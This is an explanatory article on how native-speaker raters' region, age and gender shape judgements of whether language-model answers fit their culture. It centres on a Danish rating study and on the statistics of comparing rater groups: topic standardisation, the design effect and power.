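# How region, age and gender affect native speakers' judgements of whether AI answers fit their culture

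## What native speakers are asked when they judge a model's cultural fit

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer questions in dozens of languages. Many of these questions are about everyday life in a particular place, such as what to bring to a dinner, how to ask a boss for leave or what to cook for a holiday. A model can answer in flawless Korean or Danish and still describe a way of life that few Koreans or Danes would recognise. To check for this, developers and researchers ask native speakers whether a model's answers suit their culture. The results are used as a measure of the model's *cultural alignment*, which here means how far members of a culture find its answers correct, fitting and acceptable.

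Members of a culture disagree, and some of their disagreement may be related to the region where they grew up, their age and their gender. How much depends first on what they were shown and what they thought they were judging.

Suppose a Korean asks a chatbot how the family should celebrate a father's sixtieth birthday, called *hwangap*. The chatbot recommends the traditional banquet, at which the children bow to their parent across a table piled with food. A woman of seventy from a farming county may find the answer entirely right. Her grandson in Seoul may reject it, because the families he knows go to a restaurant or take a trip, and save any large party for the seventieth birthday. These two native speakers disagree about the answer, although neither is mistaken about Korea.

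### From recruitment to score

Researchers call a person who judges a model's answer a *rater* (or annotator). *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) lists recruiting people with native backgrounds among the most difficult parts of the work. Panels therefore tend to be small. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) used two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters for most of its judgements. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in model answers, used 44 raters from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, most of whom came through universities and the recruitment site Prolific.

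Next the researchers need prompts, the questions or tasks given to the model. Some let the raters write them, as Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) did with Danes in *DaKultur*. This brings in what people actually wonder about, including questions with no single good answer. Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *Daisy*, object to one of those Danish prompts, "What are Danish families like?", because any general reply hides differences of class, region and generation. Other researchers choose the prompts themselves. The *JuICE* team wrote forty on food, holidays, family and similar subjects and used them in all four countries. Guo and colleagues took questions from existing datasets and added new ones from international students, who searched social media for posts about culture shock. That search is more likely to find customs that surprise people abroad than customs that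 differ between two provinces at home.

One or more models then answer each prompt, and the raters usually see the answers without the models' names. Each *item* a rater judges consists of a prompt and one answer.

Raters can judge an answer in several ways. The simplest is to accept or reject it with a thumbs up or down. Guo and colleagues had raters rank nine models' answers to the same question by cultural appropriateness and score each from 1 to 10. Raters for *JuICE* highlighted the words that seemed wrong to them, explained why and graded how serious the error was. This takes much longer than a thumbs up or down, but it records the reason for the rater's judgement.

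The last step is to average the judgements. When raters accept or reject each answer, the result is an *acceptance rate*, the number of accepted answers divided by the number judged. Suppose nine in ten older Koreans accept the banquet answer and one in ten younger Koreans does. A panel of fifty older and fifty younger raters gives 45 + 5 acceptances out of 100, a rate of 50%. A panel of ten older and ninety younger raters gives 9 + 9, or 18%, even though the answer and each age group's opinion of it are the same.

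Some projects require raters to agree instead. *JuICE* included an error only if every human who checked it agreed. The share of flagged errors that a second rater from the same country confirmed ranged from 64% in American answers to 87% in Bengali ones. This rule filters out raters' mistakes, but also real errors that only one rater could recognise.

### Four meanings of a rejection

A rater might give the birthday answer a thumbs-down because the Korean is clumsy, a fact is wrong, the advice breaks a norm, or the custom it describes is real but not one the rater's own family follows. Region, age and gender affect each of these judgements differently.

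One language error in *JuICE* is the phrase "hwangap 60", which is redundant because *hwangap* already means the sixtieth birthday. Koreans of any age or province could spot it. Native speakers are more likely to disagree about tone. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports that native speakers catch grammatical text that no Pole would find natural, but what sounds natural varies with dialect and with each generation's slang. A rater from the capital may take a regional word for a mistake. The instructions in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), where participants score prompts instead of answers, guard against this by telling participants not to automatically treat dialect, informal language or switching between languages as errors. Gender probably affects judgements of language least, although some languages, including Japanese, have expressions that speakers associate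 with men or with women.

Some raters are more likely than others to notice a factual mistake, even though the facts are the same for everyone. One answer in *JuICE* wrongly stated that Universitas Gadjah Mada, in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, offers a bachelor's degree in environmental science. A former student would notice the mistake, but a rater from Sumatra might well accept the answer. A group may therefore accept more answers because it knows less about the subject.

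Almost everyone in a country may share a norm. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) cites a test question in which a dinner guest starts eating with her left hand, which most Indians, young or old, would probably call bad manners. Other norms apply more strictly to some people than to others. *JuICE* counts as an error the statement that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites, since people generally expect it in malls and markets too. They expect it more of women than of men, and more in Aceh, a province that enforces Islamic dress by law, than in mostly Hindu Bali. A rater's gender and home province could plausibly affect how serious the error seems.

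When raters reject a custom that is real but not their own, the rejection is the hardest kind to recognise in the data because it looks like any other error. In one *JuICE* item, a character holds a soda in a Seoul sports bar during a big football match. According to the error note, people can drink soda there, but beer is overwhelmingly the norm. A Korean who does not drink alcohol might not have marked this as an error. *JuICE* also gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh that puts its character in a coffee shop, where "any local reader" would expect a roadside tea stall. Thirteen of the fourteen Bangladeshi raters were men, and men gather at tea stalls in Bangladesh far more than women do. Women might also expect the tea stall, but one woman is too few to tell. Region, age and gender directly affect this kind of rejection because they influence which customs a person has lived with.

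Whether a rater should reject an answer on that ground depends on the instructions, which differ between evaluations. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, participants judge "contextual fit rather than moral acceptability". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), whose raters check translated questions and answers, defines cultural appropriateness as the preservation of names, periods and assumptions, and excludes subjective preference. Under either definition, the grandson ought to accept the banquet, since holding one is perfectly Korean. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), by contrast, English, French and Chinese speakers rated from 1 to 7 how relevant a cultural detail was to their own language-linked context. On that scale, he could honestly give the banquet a 2. Guo and colleagues wanted their ratings to reflect the expectations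 of native speakers in general, which requires each rater to speak for compatriots as well.

In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025), a test of Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish, three native speakers per language scored fluency, factual accuracy and cultural appropriateness separately. This keeps bad grammar and false claims out of the cultural score, but a breach of a norm and an unfamiliar custom can still lower it in the same way. With only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, all four reasons for rejecting an answer look the same, and each rater chooses privately whether to answer for the country or for the family. Two groups could then differ in their acceptance rates because they understood the task differently.

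### Judged alignment and survey-based alignment

"Cultural alignment" can also refer to a measurement that uses no raters. Researchers give a values survey to the model and compare its answers with those of human respondents. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) does this with the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs that has run since 1981. Agarwal and colleagues used this method and report that the average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any of the six Indian models they tested.

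This *survey-based alignment* concerns the opinions a model states when asked. *Judged alignment* concerns whether people accept the model's answers to questions like their own. A model could match the Korean average on respect for parents and still give bad advice about the birthday, or it could give excellent advice about the banquet while its survey answers resemble a Californian's.

The survey-based measure is also sensitive to how the test is run. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number in place of the full text. This often changed the replies by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others, but when given a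 neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, found that GPT-4o matched Chinese respondents more closely when it reasoned before answering, with its score rising from 0.60 to 0.68. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models on ten questions and found that noise from random variation and rewording was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 usable cases. Stronger models have since overtaken those tested in all three papers, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

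Human raters are inconsistent too, but a disagreement between two Koreans about the banquet may contain information about Korea. When a model changes its answer because the options are listed in reverse order, the change provides very little information about any culture.

### What "native speaker" leaves open

Anthropologists call the variation in knowledge, practice and judgement among members of one culture *intra-cultural diversity*. Pertti and Gretel Pelto, who popularised the term, argued in *American Ethnologist* in 1975 that their colleagues had too readily treated a culture as a set of ideas that all its members share. John Roberts had already described wide differences between individuals and between households among the Navajo and the Zuni in the 1950s and 1960s, but few ethnographers had tried to measure such variation. Some anthropologists dislike the term because to speak of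 diversity within a culture is to assume that cultures have clear borders.

The three parts of the definition can lead to different judgements. The grandson knows what a *hwangap* banquet is, but his family does not hold one, so he might accept or reject the chatbot's advice depending on which of those facts he thinks the question is about.

Calling both him and his grandmother native speakers records none of this. The label indicates something about how a person acquired a language, but not their region, generation or social position. Even what it indicates about acquisition is unclear. In *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers use the term inconsistently, conflating the age at which people learned a language, the order and setting in which they learned it, and their social or cultural identity. Arabic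 is an official language in more than twenty countries, but in *CARE* two main raters represented Arab culture as a whole.

*JuICE* was stricter than most in requiring raters to have spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Young people meet this requirement more easily because they have had less time to move away, and it doesn't specify where in the country raters must have lived. Of the ten Korean raters, nine were women, eight were 24 or younger and none was over 34. They could competently judge an answer about *hwangap*, the 60th-birthday celebration, but all were decades away from their own. *JuICE* warns that its collection may overrepresent the errors that younger and more educated speakers notice. It did publish its raters' demographics, which few collections do. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues,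 2026) audited 51 multilingual test collections and found that only eight reported demographic details such as the raters' geographic origin, ethnicity or education.

Comparing groups requires knowing which items each rater judged, as well as who the raters are. In a *crossed design*, raters from every group judge the same items. Grandmother and grandson both read the banquet answer, so any difference between their verdicts comes from them. In a *nested design*, each rater or group judges its own items, as in the Danish study, where people rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. If the grandmother asks about birthdays and the grandson asks about military service, she may accept more of the answers just because the chatbot answers questions about birthdays better, even if their standards are identical. Many evaluations fall between the two designs. In Guo and colleagues' study,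 each additional rater scored answers to 75 questions that the main raters had already covered, and only the main raters scored the rest.

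## The Danish study that compared raters by region, age and gender

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues are among the few researchers who have asked raters where they grew up and then compared the groups. They had 63 Danish speakers ask three language models questions about Danish culture and accept or reject the answers. Their main finding was that a model trained on a large amount of Danish text did far better than two that were not. They also remark that current models seem to suit men under 30 from the capital slightly better than other Danes, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

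### How the study worked

The study ran online for two months. The researchers, most of them at the IT University of Copenhagen, advertised it mainly at higher education institutions, though word of mouth also brought in some people from outside.

On the first page, participants read that the study was about the "virtual assistants' knowledge of Danish culture", which included norms, art, laws, beliefs, customs and habits. They could then state the region where they grew up, their age in decades and their gender. The team asked for no other personal details because it considered these the most likely to affect cultural judgements and did not want a long form to put off casual visitors. Of the 63 participants, 59 gave at least some of this information.

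Each participant then wrote their own prompt, because a prepared list would have steered people towards subjects the researchers had thought of. In early trials, participants often chatted to the models, with openings such as "Hello! Could you tell me about...?", and the models often replied "Yes, I can" and stopped. The team therefore reworded the instructions to ask for one question or one task at a time.

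Participants saw three answers in random order and gave each a thumbs up or down, with an optional comment. In the paper's example, someone asks for the easiest way to get around Copenhagen. One answer is "To have a bike", with a comment below it that this is not possible for everyone. The instructions didn't explain what should earn a thumbs up. The emphasis on knowledge may have encouraged people to judge facts more than manners or taste.

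Afterwards, five other Danish speakers divided the material among themselves. They checked whether each prompt depended on Danish culture and sorted the prompts into topics, which they developed as they read. About 94% of the prompts passed. In the notes to their published data, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues say the validators also checked whether the judgements were coherent. That would catch careless clicking, but a strict validator might also have thrown out an unusual opinion. After validation, 346 prompts and 1,038 judged answers remained, an average of five to six prompts per participant.

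### What they accepted

All three models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, at its smallest size of 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each model on requests and answers that software had translated into Danish. One started from Meta's basic version of Llama 2 and another from its chat version. The third, SnakModel, also started from the basic version, but its developers first trained it on ordinary Danish text. Four of the study's five authors had built SnakModel, so it matters that participants saw the answers in random order.

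Participants accepted 42.4% of SnakModel's answers, 15.0% of those from the chat-based model and 13.9% of those from the basic one. On food and traditions, they accepted SnakModel's answers more than ten times as often as the other models'. Training on Danish text helped more with unwritten knowledge, such as lifestyle and norms, than with facts about politics or geography.

The researchers compared these verdicts with automatic tests. SnakModel also did best at explaining Danish proverbs, scoring 71.1 against 57.3 and 49.1 for the other two models, and at answering questions from Danish citizenship tests, scoring 71.9 against 55.6 and 58.5. When classifying tweets as positive or negative, all three models scored within four points of each other. The researchers find it encouraging that small tests of native material agreed with the human raters. However, they compared only three models,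 and the two weaker ones ranked in the opposite order on the citizenship test. Such tests also score answers against a fixed key, so they cannot measure disagreement among Danes.

All three models are now far out of date, so their acceptance rates don't describe current models. The reasons for rejecting an answer have probably changed too. Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of the language. If a model seldom gets facts wrong, a larger share of rejections should concern customs and taste, on which a student in Copenhagen and a pensioner in Jutland are more likely to differ. Small gaps between groups in this study therefore don't imply small gaps today.

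### What women and men asked about

The validators sorted the prompts into twelve topics and a group for the rest. Women tended towards food, lifestyle, education and norms, and men towards politics, trivia and geography. The table gives each topic's share of the prompts and the number of prompts calculated from that share.

| Topic | Share | Prompts | Example | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
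| Food | 19.1% | 66 | Whether herring can go on French bread | Women |
| Traditions | 14.7% | 51 | What to do with a single 25-year-old | |
| Lifestyle | 11.3% | 39 | What to prepare for a day at the beach | Women |
| Norms | 9.5% | 33 | How the "law of Jante" affects Danes | Women |
| Trivia | 9.5% | 33 | The year Southern Jutland rejoined Denmark | Men |
| Politics | 7.2% | 25 | How to join a regional parliament | Men |
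| Language | 6.4% | 22 | What being "a pineapple in its own juice" means | |
| Arts | 5.5% | 19 | Five popular television programmes | |
| Geography | 4.6% | 16 | Where to holiday in the south | Men |
| Transport | 4.6% | 16 | Whether cyclists may turn left at a traffic light | |
| Education | 4.0% | 14 | The best university for studying AI | Women |
| Work | 2.6% | 9 | How to ask a manager for a raise | |
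| Other | 0.9% | 3 | | |

Some of these preferences rest on very few prompts. Women and men together wrote only about 14 on education.

The politics prompts mostly concern how the system works and who is in it. Participants avoided politically and morally charged subjects even though they were anonymous. They also rarely described a dilemma and asked the model to resolve it, probably because such prompts take longer to write. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the collection covers matters on which Danes seem to mostly agree. The collection is therefore a weak test of how much Danes disagree. Danes of different ages would probably differ more over immigration or how to raise children than over what to take to the beach.

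Nielsen and colleagues also criticise the prompts, arguing that the study mixes several kinds of knowledge without distinguishing them. Besides the question about Danish families, they object to "Do you know Faser?", which they consider niche pop culture, and to a question about what Danes order at cafés, which they think invites stereotypes. In their view, a question about picking mushrooms in the forest is about law, and a request to plan a day out in Copenhagen calls for a practical recommendation.

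A question that only some Danes understand can be useful for comparing groups, though the complaint is reasonable for a test of what Danes have in common. If people in their twenties recognise Faser and their parents do not, a test made up only of things every Dane knows would miss that difference between generations. But only the person who wrote the Faser prompt rated the answers, so nobody knows how an older Dane would have rated them.

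### How the researchers merged the groups

With 63 participants, the team could not compare five regions and five age ranges separately, so it compared women with men, participants under 30 with those 30 or over, and the Capital Region with everywhere else.

The gender comparison loses the least detail. It covers 28 women and 28 men, and leaves out the three people who chose "other" and the four who did not answer.

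The regional comparison loses much more detail because it puts participants from the four regions outside the Capital Region into one group. The published percentages correspond to 25 participants from the Capital Region, 14 from Zealand, seven from Mid Jutland, six from Southern Denmark and three from North Jutland. Another four chose "other", an option for people who had grown up abroad, for example. Nearly half of the Danes from outside the Capital Region came from neighbouring Zealand. Someone from Roskilde, half an hour from Copenhagen by train, is in the same group as someone from Skagen, at the northern tip of Jutland. Someone from Bornholm, a Baltic island with its own dialect, is grouped with people from Copenhagen because the island belongs to the Capital Region.

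The researchers acknowledge that the Capital Region's share of participants was 7 percentage points above its share of the population, while Jutland and Southern Denmark fell short by 4 to 12 points. Zealand was also overrepresented. About one Dane in seven lives there, but more than one participant in five grew up there. Together, the two eastern regions supplied 62% of the participants, although they have slightly less than half of Denmark's population. The study asked only where people had grown up, so some of the Jutlanders who heard about it through a university may have lived in Copenhagen for years.

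Nobody under 20 or over 70 took part, so the younger group contains only people in their twenties, while the older group ranges from 30 to about 70. The split puts a 31-year-old, who probably has more in common with a 28-year-old, in the same group as someone about to retire. If attitudes change gradually with age, this makes the difference between generations look smaller than it is.

The appendix has one bar chart for each comparison, showing how many answers each group accepted and rejected on each topic. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues don't label the bars with numbers or give any group's acceptance rate in the text. They write only that younger participants and those from the capital reported "slightly higher acceptance rates".

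Some of the bars must represent very few judgements. For example, the 16 geography prompts produced 48 answers, which the chart divides between two groups and then into accepted and rejected. The charts also do not separate the three models, so they appear to combine SnakModel's answers with those of the other two. Participants rejected about 85% of the other two models' answers, which left little room for groups to differ. Separate charts for SnakModel, whose answers divided participants more evenly, would have been more informative.

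### Men under 30 from the capital

In the paper's discussion of its limitations, the researchers write that models "seem to" align slightly better with young men from the capital. They give this as an example of why developers should know who did the rating. The wording is cautious, but readers tend to remember and repeat this kind of claim.

The researchers write that younger participants and those from the capital accepted slightly more answers, which supports two parts of the claim. The only gender difference they describe is in the topics participants chose, so the word "male" must be based on the bars in the appendix. They report no significance test for any of the three comparisons, and the gaps could be due to chance or to the different questions each group asked.

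They also did not analyse the combined group. Even if men, people under 30 and people from the capital each accept more answers than their counterparts, it does not follow that young men from the capital accept the most. An invented example with only age and region shows why. Suppose that each of four groups judges 100 answers and accepts this many:

| | Capital | Elsewhere | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
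| Under 30 | 20 | 35 | 27.5% |
| 30 and over | 35 | 10 | 22.5% |
| Both ages | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25% |

Younger people could accept more answers than older people, and people from the capital more than people from elsewhere, while young people from the capital accept only 20%, less than the overall average. This could happen if, for example, young Copenhageners were especially critical of answers about their own city. The real figures may look nothing like this, but separate comparisons by region, age and gender cannot rule it out.

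The study probably included very few men under 30 from the capital. If age, region and gender were unrelated among the participants, about 11 of the 63 would have been men from the capital. If half of those were under 30, the remark would describe five or six people. The remark also extends their judgements to "contemporary models", although the participants had judged only three small models related to Llama 2.

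Other researchers could check part of this, because the team has released the data for non-commercial research to anyone who accepts its conditions and shares their contact details. Each record contains the prompt, the three answers and verdicts, any comments, the topic, and the participant's region, age range and gender if given. Researchers could therefore easily calculate how often men under 30 from the capital accepted SnakModel's answers.

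The number of men behind that figure would be harder to find out. The website gave each participant a session number so that they could later ask the team to delete their answers, but the published list of fields does not include it. A group's rate could come from six people who wrote five prompts each, or mostly from one person who wrote twenty.

### Newer Nordic tests

No Danish or other Nordic study seems to have repeated the comparison with current models. Most of the newer tests measure factual knowledge instead. For *Daisy*, Nielsen and colleagues had a language model write 741 questions from Wikipedia pages about the Danish Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that the government published in 2006. A single native speaker with a background in anthropology then approved or corrected each question. The researchers preferred the canon to the citizenship test partly because the test and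 its answers circulate online, where models may have learned them. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) found that models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and more Swedish training knew about as much about Sweden as a multilingual model three times their size, which fits the Danish result for SnakModel. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, among other material. Each question in these tests has a correct answer, so the tests don't measure how judgements of the models vary with a rater's region, age or gender.

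*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer and uses the kind of dilemma that the earlier participants rarely wrote. The dilemmas come from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of usually three guests has advised listeners on their personal problems since 2003. In one dilemma, a woman's partner, Finn, still sees his former girlfriend Pia and mentions it only when asked. The researchers collected 3,023 dilemmas and gave them to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

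They then used language models to list every action that the panel or the chatbot recommended or advised against, and to find the actions on both lists. Suppose the panel advises the woman to talk to Finn about the secrecy and not to forbid him to see Pia, while a chatbot recommends the talk and couples therapy. One measure divides the number of agreements by the total number of suggestions from both sides, which gives one in four, or 0.25. The other covers only the actions that both sides mentioned and gives 1, because both recommended the talk. The average of the two measures is 0.625. Two identical lists would average only 0.75, because the first measure counts each shared suggestion twice in the total.

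The best model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.516, and a model from the Danish company Ordbogen came last of the five in the published ranking with 0.484. So a Danish model had no advantage here, unlike in the earlier study. But the two results are hard to compare because Kostiuk and colleagues did not ask any Danes to rate the models' advice and did not check whether their scores match human judgements. Mistral Small also gave shorter and more general recommendations, which may be easier to match with what a panel said.

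The programme usually chooses guests who differ in gender, age, occupation and home region. Kostiuk and colleagues combine their advice into a single reference for each dilemma, so the comparison between groups leaves out any disagreement between, for example, a young guest from Copenhagen and an older one from Jutland. The guests may also have withheld controversial opinions on air. But the episode records name the guests, and the researchers used software to separate the voices in the recordings. Someone could look up where and when the guests were born and compare which guests' advice the models' answers most resemble.

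## Testing whether a gap between groups is a gap in judgement

In the Danish study, younger participants and those from the capital accepted slightly more answers than the rest. A gap like this can appear even when neither age nor region affects judgement. The groups may have asked about different things, or a group may have had so few raters that a few unusually strict or generous people shifted its average. Researchers can partly correct for different questions afterwards, but if they had too few raters, they need to recruit more.

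### When groups ask about different things

In an invented example, every rater accepts 50% of a chatbot's answers about food and 20% of its answers about politics. Older raters ask about food 60% of the time and politics 40%. Younger raters ask about food 20% of the time and politics 80%. The older group accepts 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38% of its answers, and the younger group accepts 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26%. This 12-point gap is a *composition effect*, meaning it arises because the groups rated different items.

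A composition effect can also hide a real difference or reverse it. Suppose the younger raters accept 55% of the food answers and 25% of the politics answers, 5 points more than the older raters on each topic. Their overall rate is then 31%, still 7 points below the older group's.

Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. A town with many pensioners has more deaths per thousand people than a university town, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. Demographers usually correct for this with *direct standardisation*, which applies each town's death rate at every age to the same imaginary population. For raters, the equivalent is to apply each group's acceptance rate on every topic to the same mix of topics. With 40% food and 60% politics, both groups in the original example accept 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32% of answers, and the gap disappears.

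In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a gap into two parts, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, compare with a later method from economics. Applied to raters, the calculation for each topic is:

- topic mix = difference in the topic's share × average of the two acceptance rates
- judgement = difference in acceptance rates × average of the topic's two shares

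Summing over the topics gives the two parts of the gap, topic mix and judgement. In the original example, topic mix accounts for 12 points (0.4 × 50 − 0.4 × 20) and judgement accounts for none.

Now suppose younger raters accept only 40% of the food answers, while everything else stays the same. Their overall rate falls to 24%, and the gap grows to 14 points. The topic mix accounts for 0.4 × 45 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 points. Judgement accounts for the other 4, because the groups differ by 10 points on food, and food makes up 40% of the questions on average.

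Those 4 points depend on averaging the two groups' shares. The difference in judgement accounts for 6 points with the older group's mix of topics and 2 with the younger group's. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that such choices can produce quite different results when two groups differ in both their mix and their rates. Reporting the gap for each topic avoids having to choose a mix. It also shows when one group is more generous about food and the other about politics, so that the differences cancel out in the total.

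Economists usually do the same thing with regression. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973 to study wage gaps, and many researchers now call these methods the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that an ordinary linear regression gives exactly Kitagawa's answer when the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variables are categories. Regression can also include features that aren't categories, such as the length of a prompt, but it then assumes that acceptance rises or falls in a straight line with each feature. More flexible versions avoid this assumption, but *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that they can assign a gap to the wrong cause.

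Kitagawa's method needs only each group's topic shares and acceptance rates, so a research team could publish them without releasing individual answers. Anyone with access to the Danish data could calculate these figures. Women's and men's different interests might distort the comparison, but differences between the models would not, because all three models answered every prompt.

Standardisation corrects only for the categories that researchers record. In the Danish study, "food" covers every question about eating, including one about herring on French bread. If older participants asked about well-known dishes and younger ones about new restaurants, the older group might get better answers within the same topic. The calculation would then count that difference in answer quality as a difference in judgement. The "judgement" part of an acceptance gap is an unexplained remainder, like the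 part of the wage gap between men and women that Oaxaca treated as an estimate of discrimination. Economists have argued ever since about what else that part might contain.

Narrower categories would help, but they would soon contain too few prompts. Splitting the 14 or so Danish prompts on education into schools and universities would leave some groups with two or three prompts, and a group that wrote none in a category would have no acceptance rate to standardise there.

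### Giving every group the same questions

A crossed design removes the composition effect because raters from every group judge the same items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe a rare complete example, the DICES dataset, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Each of its 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so any difference between older and younger raters cannot come from their having judged different conversations.

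The shared items also make the comparison more precise. Some questions are much harder for a chatbot than others, and when each group asks its own, one group may ask more of the hard ones by chance. In a crossed design, a hard question lowers both groups' acceptance rates and has little effect on the gap between them.

If all raters get the same questions, somebody has to choose them, which the Danish study avoided by letting participants write their own. A researcher in Copenhagen who writes one list for all of Denmark may leave out the subjects on which a fisherman in Skagen would find the chatbot's answers least informed. Raters also lose the advantage of having asked the question themselves. Someone who wants to ask a manager for a raise knows what useful advice would contain, while a pensioner given the same question has to imagine the situation.

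The topic mix may also matter to a developer. If a chatbot handles food better than politics, people who ask about food get better answers. In the original example, 38% and 26% correctly describe what older and younger users experience. They are misleading only if someone takes them as evidence that younger people are stricter.

A compromise is to collect questions from every group and have each rater judge a random selection, with raters from every group judging each question. Researchers can then also check whether people are more generous towards answers to questions from their own group.

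Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) used a partly similar arrangement for advertising in *Creativity Benchmark*, although they wrote the prompts with industry bodies. They balanced the brands and types of prompt across 678 marketing professionals, who made 11,012 choices between pairs of ideas from different models. Raters in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. Splitting the raters by age or gender did not significantly change the order of the models. Age and gender could still affect acceptance, because a strict rater and a generous one can choose the same idea from a pair even if only the generous one would have accepted it on its own. The models were also so close together that the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

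A crossed design gives all raters the same items, but it doesn't make the groups of raters alike. If most of the raters from the capital are students and most of those from Jutland are middle-aged, a regional gap may be an age gap. Researchers can compare people of the same age across regions or standardise by age as they would by topic, provided that each region has enough raters of each age.

### What sixteen verdicts from one person are worth

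The Danish study's 1,038 verdicts came from 63 people, an average of about 16.5 each. One participant might reject any answer that leaves something out, while another might give a thumbs up to anything roughly right. A second verdict from the same person therefore adds less information than one from someone new.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures the strength of this effect, here as the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between raters. At ρ = 0, one of a rater's verdicts doesn't help predict the others. At ρ = 1, each rater accepts everything or rejects everything, so further verdicts from the same rater add no information after the first.

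Survey statisticians use ρ to calculate the *design effect*, the factor by which repeated ratings from the same people increase the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per rater. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one rater's verdicts. If each verdict has variance σ² and the verdicts are independent, the sum has variance mσ². If every two verdicts have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance becomes mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large.

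The value of ρ in the Danish study is unknown, so this calculation assumes 0.2. Participants found about 24% of all the answers acceptable. With ρ = 0.2, individual acceptance rates would typically differ from that average by about 19 percentage points, so some people would accept almost nothing and others nearly half. This variation would include differences in what people asked as well as how strict they were.

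With 16.5 verdicts per person, the design effect is 1 + 15.5 × 0.2 = 4.1. The 1,038 verdicts then contain as much information as about 250 independent ones, or four per participant. Asking each person for more verdicts would help very little, because even a thousand from one rater would contain no more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent ones.

Suppose the participants form two equal groups with 519 verdicts each. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be √(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 519), or 2.65 percentage points, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, about ±5 points. The design effect widens the margin by a factor of √4.1, or about two, to roughly ±10 points. A measured gap of 6 points would look statistically significant with the first margin but be well within the range of chance with the second.

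Under these assumptions, ignoring the design effect would raise a test's false positive rate from 5% to about 33%. A researcher who compared three pairs of groups this way could expect about one significant result even if the groups in each pair did not really differ.

The margin is even wider if some people rate many more answers than others. Suppose half of the participants judged 3 answers each and the other half 30. The average would still be 16.5, but the more active raters would largely determine the result, and the margin would grow to about ±13 points. Outside researchers would struggle to estimate ρ because the published Danish data do not seem to show which verdicts came from the same person.

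Answers to the same prompt are also correlated, since all three models may fail on a question about an obscure custom. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between two answers to the same prompt and 0.2 between answers to different prompts by the same person. With three answers per prompt, this adds 2 × 0.1 to the design effect, raising it from 4.1 to 4.3 and the margin from 10.5 to 10.8 points. The increase is small because each prompt has only three answers. Sharing a prompt could also lower the correlation, because participants saw the three answers together and may have accepted the best one and rejected the others by comparison.

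Looking only at SnakModel would avoid this problem but leave much less data. With 346 answers and an acceptance rate of 42.4%, the margin of error on a gap between two equal-sized groups would be about ±14 points under the same assumptions.

### How many raters a comparison needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe the usual target of 80% as a compromise between certainty and cost. The number of independent verdicts needed in each group is approximately:

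(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power, p is the acceptance rate, and d is the gap that researchers want to detect. Detecting a gap of 5 points around an acceptance rate of 24% requires about 1,145 independent verdicts per group. The design effect of 4.1 raises this to nearly 4,700. At 16.5 verdicts per rater, each group needs roughly 280 raters. The two groups together would have about nine times as many people as took part in the Danish study.

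The table shows how the number of raters per group changes with the number of verdicts each person gives. The two values of ρ are assumptions.

| Verdicts per rater | Raters per group if ρ = 0.1 | Raters per group if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,145 | 1,145 |
| 5 | 321 | 412 |
| 16.5 | 177 | 285 |
| 50 | 135 | 247 |
| 100 | 125 | 238 |

With ρ = 0.2, increasing the verdicts per rater from 1 to 5 reduces the number of raters needed in each group by more than 700. An increase from 50 to 100 reduces it by only nine, although each rater does twice as much work.

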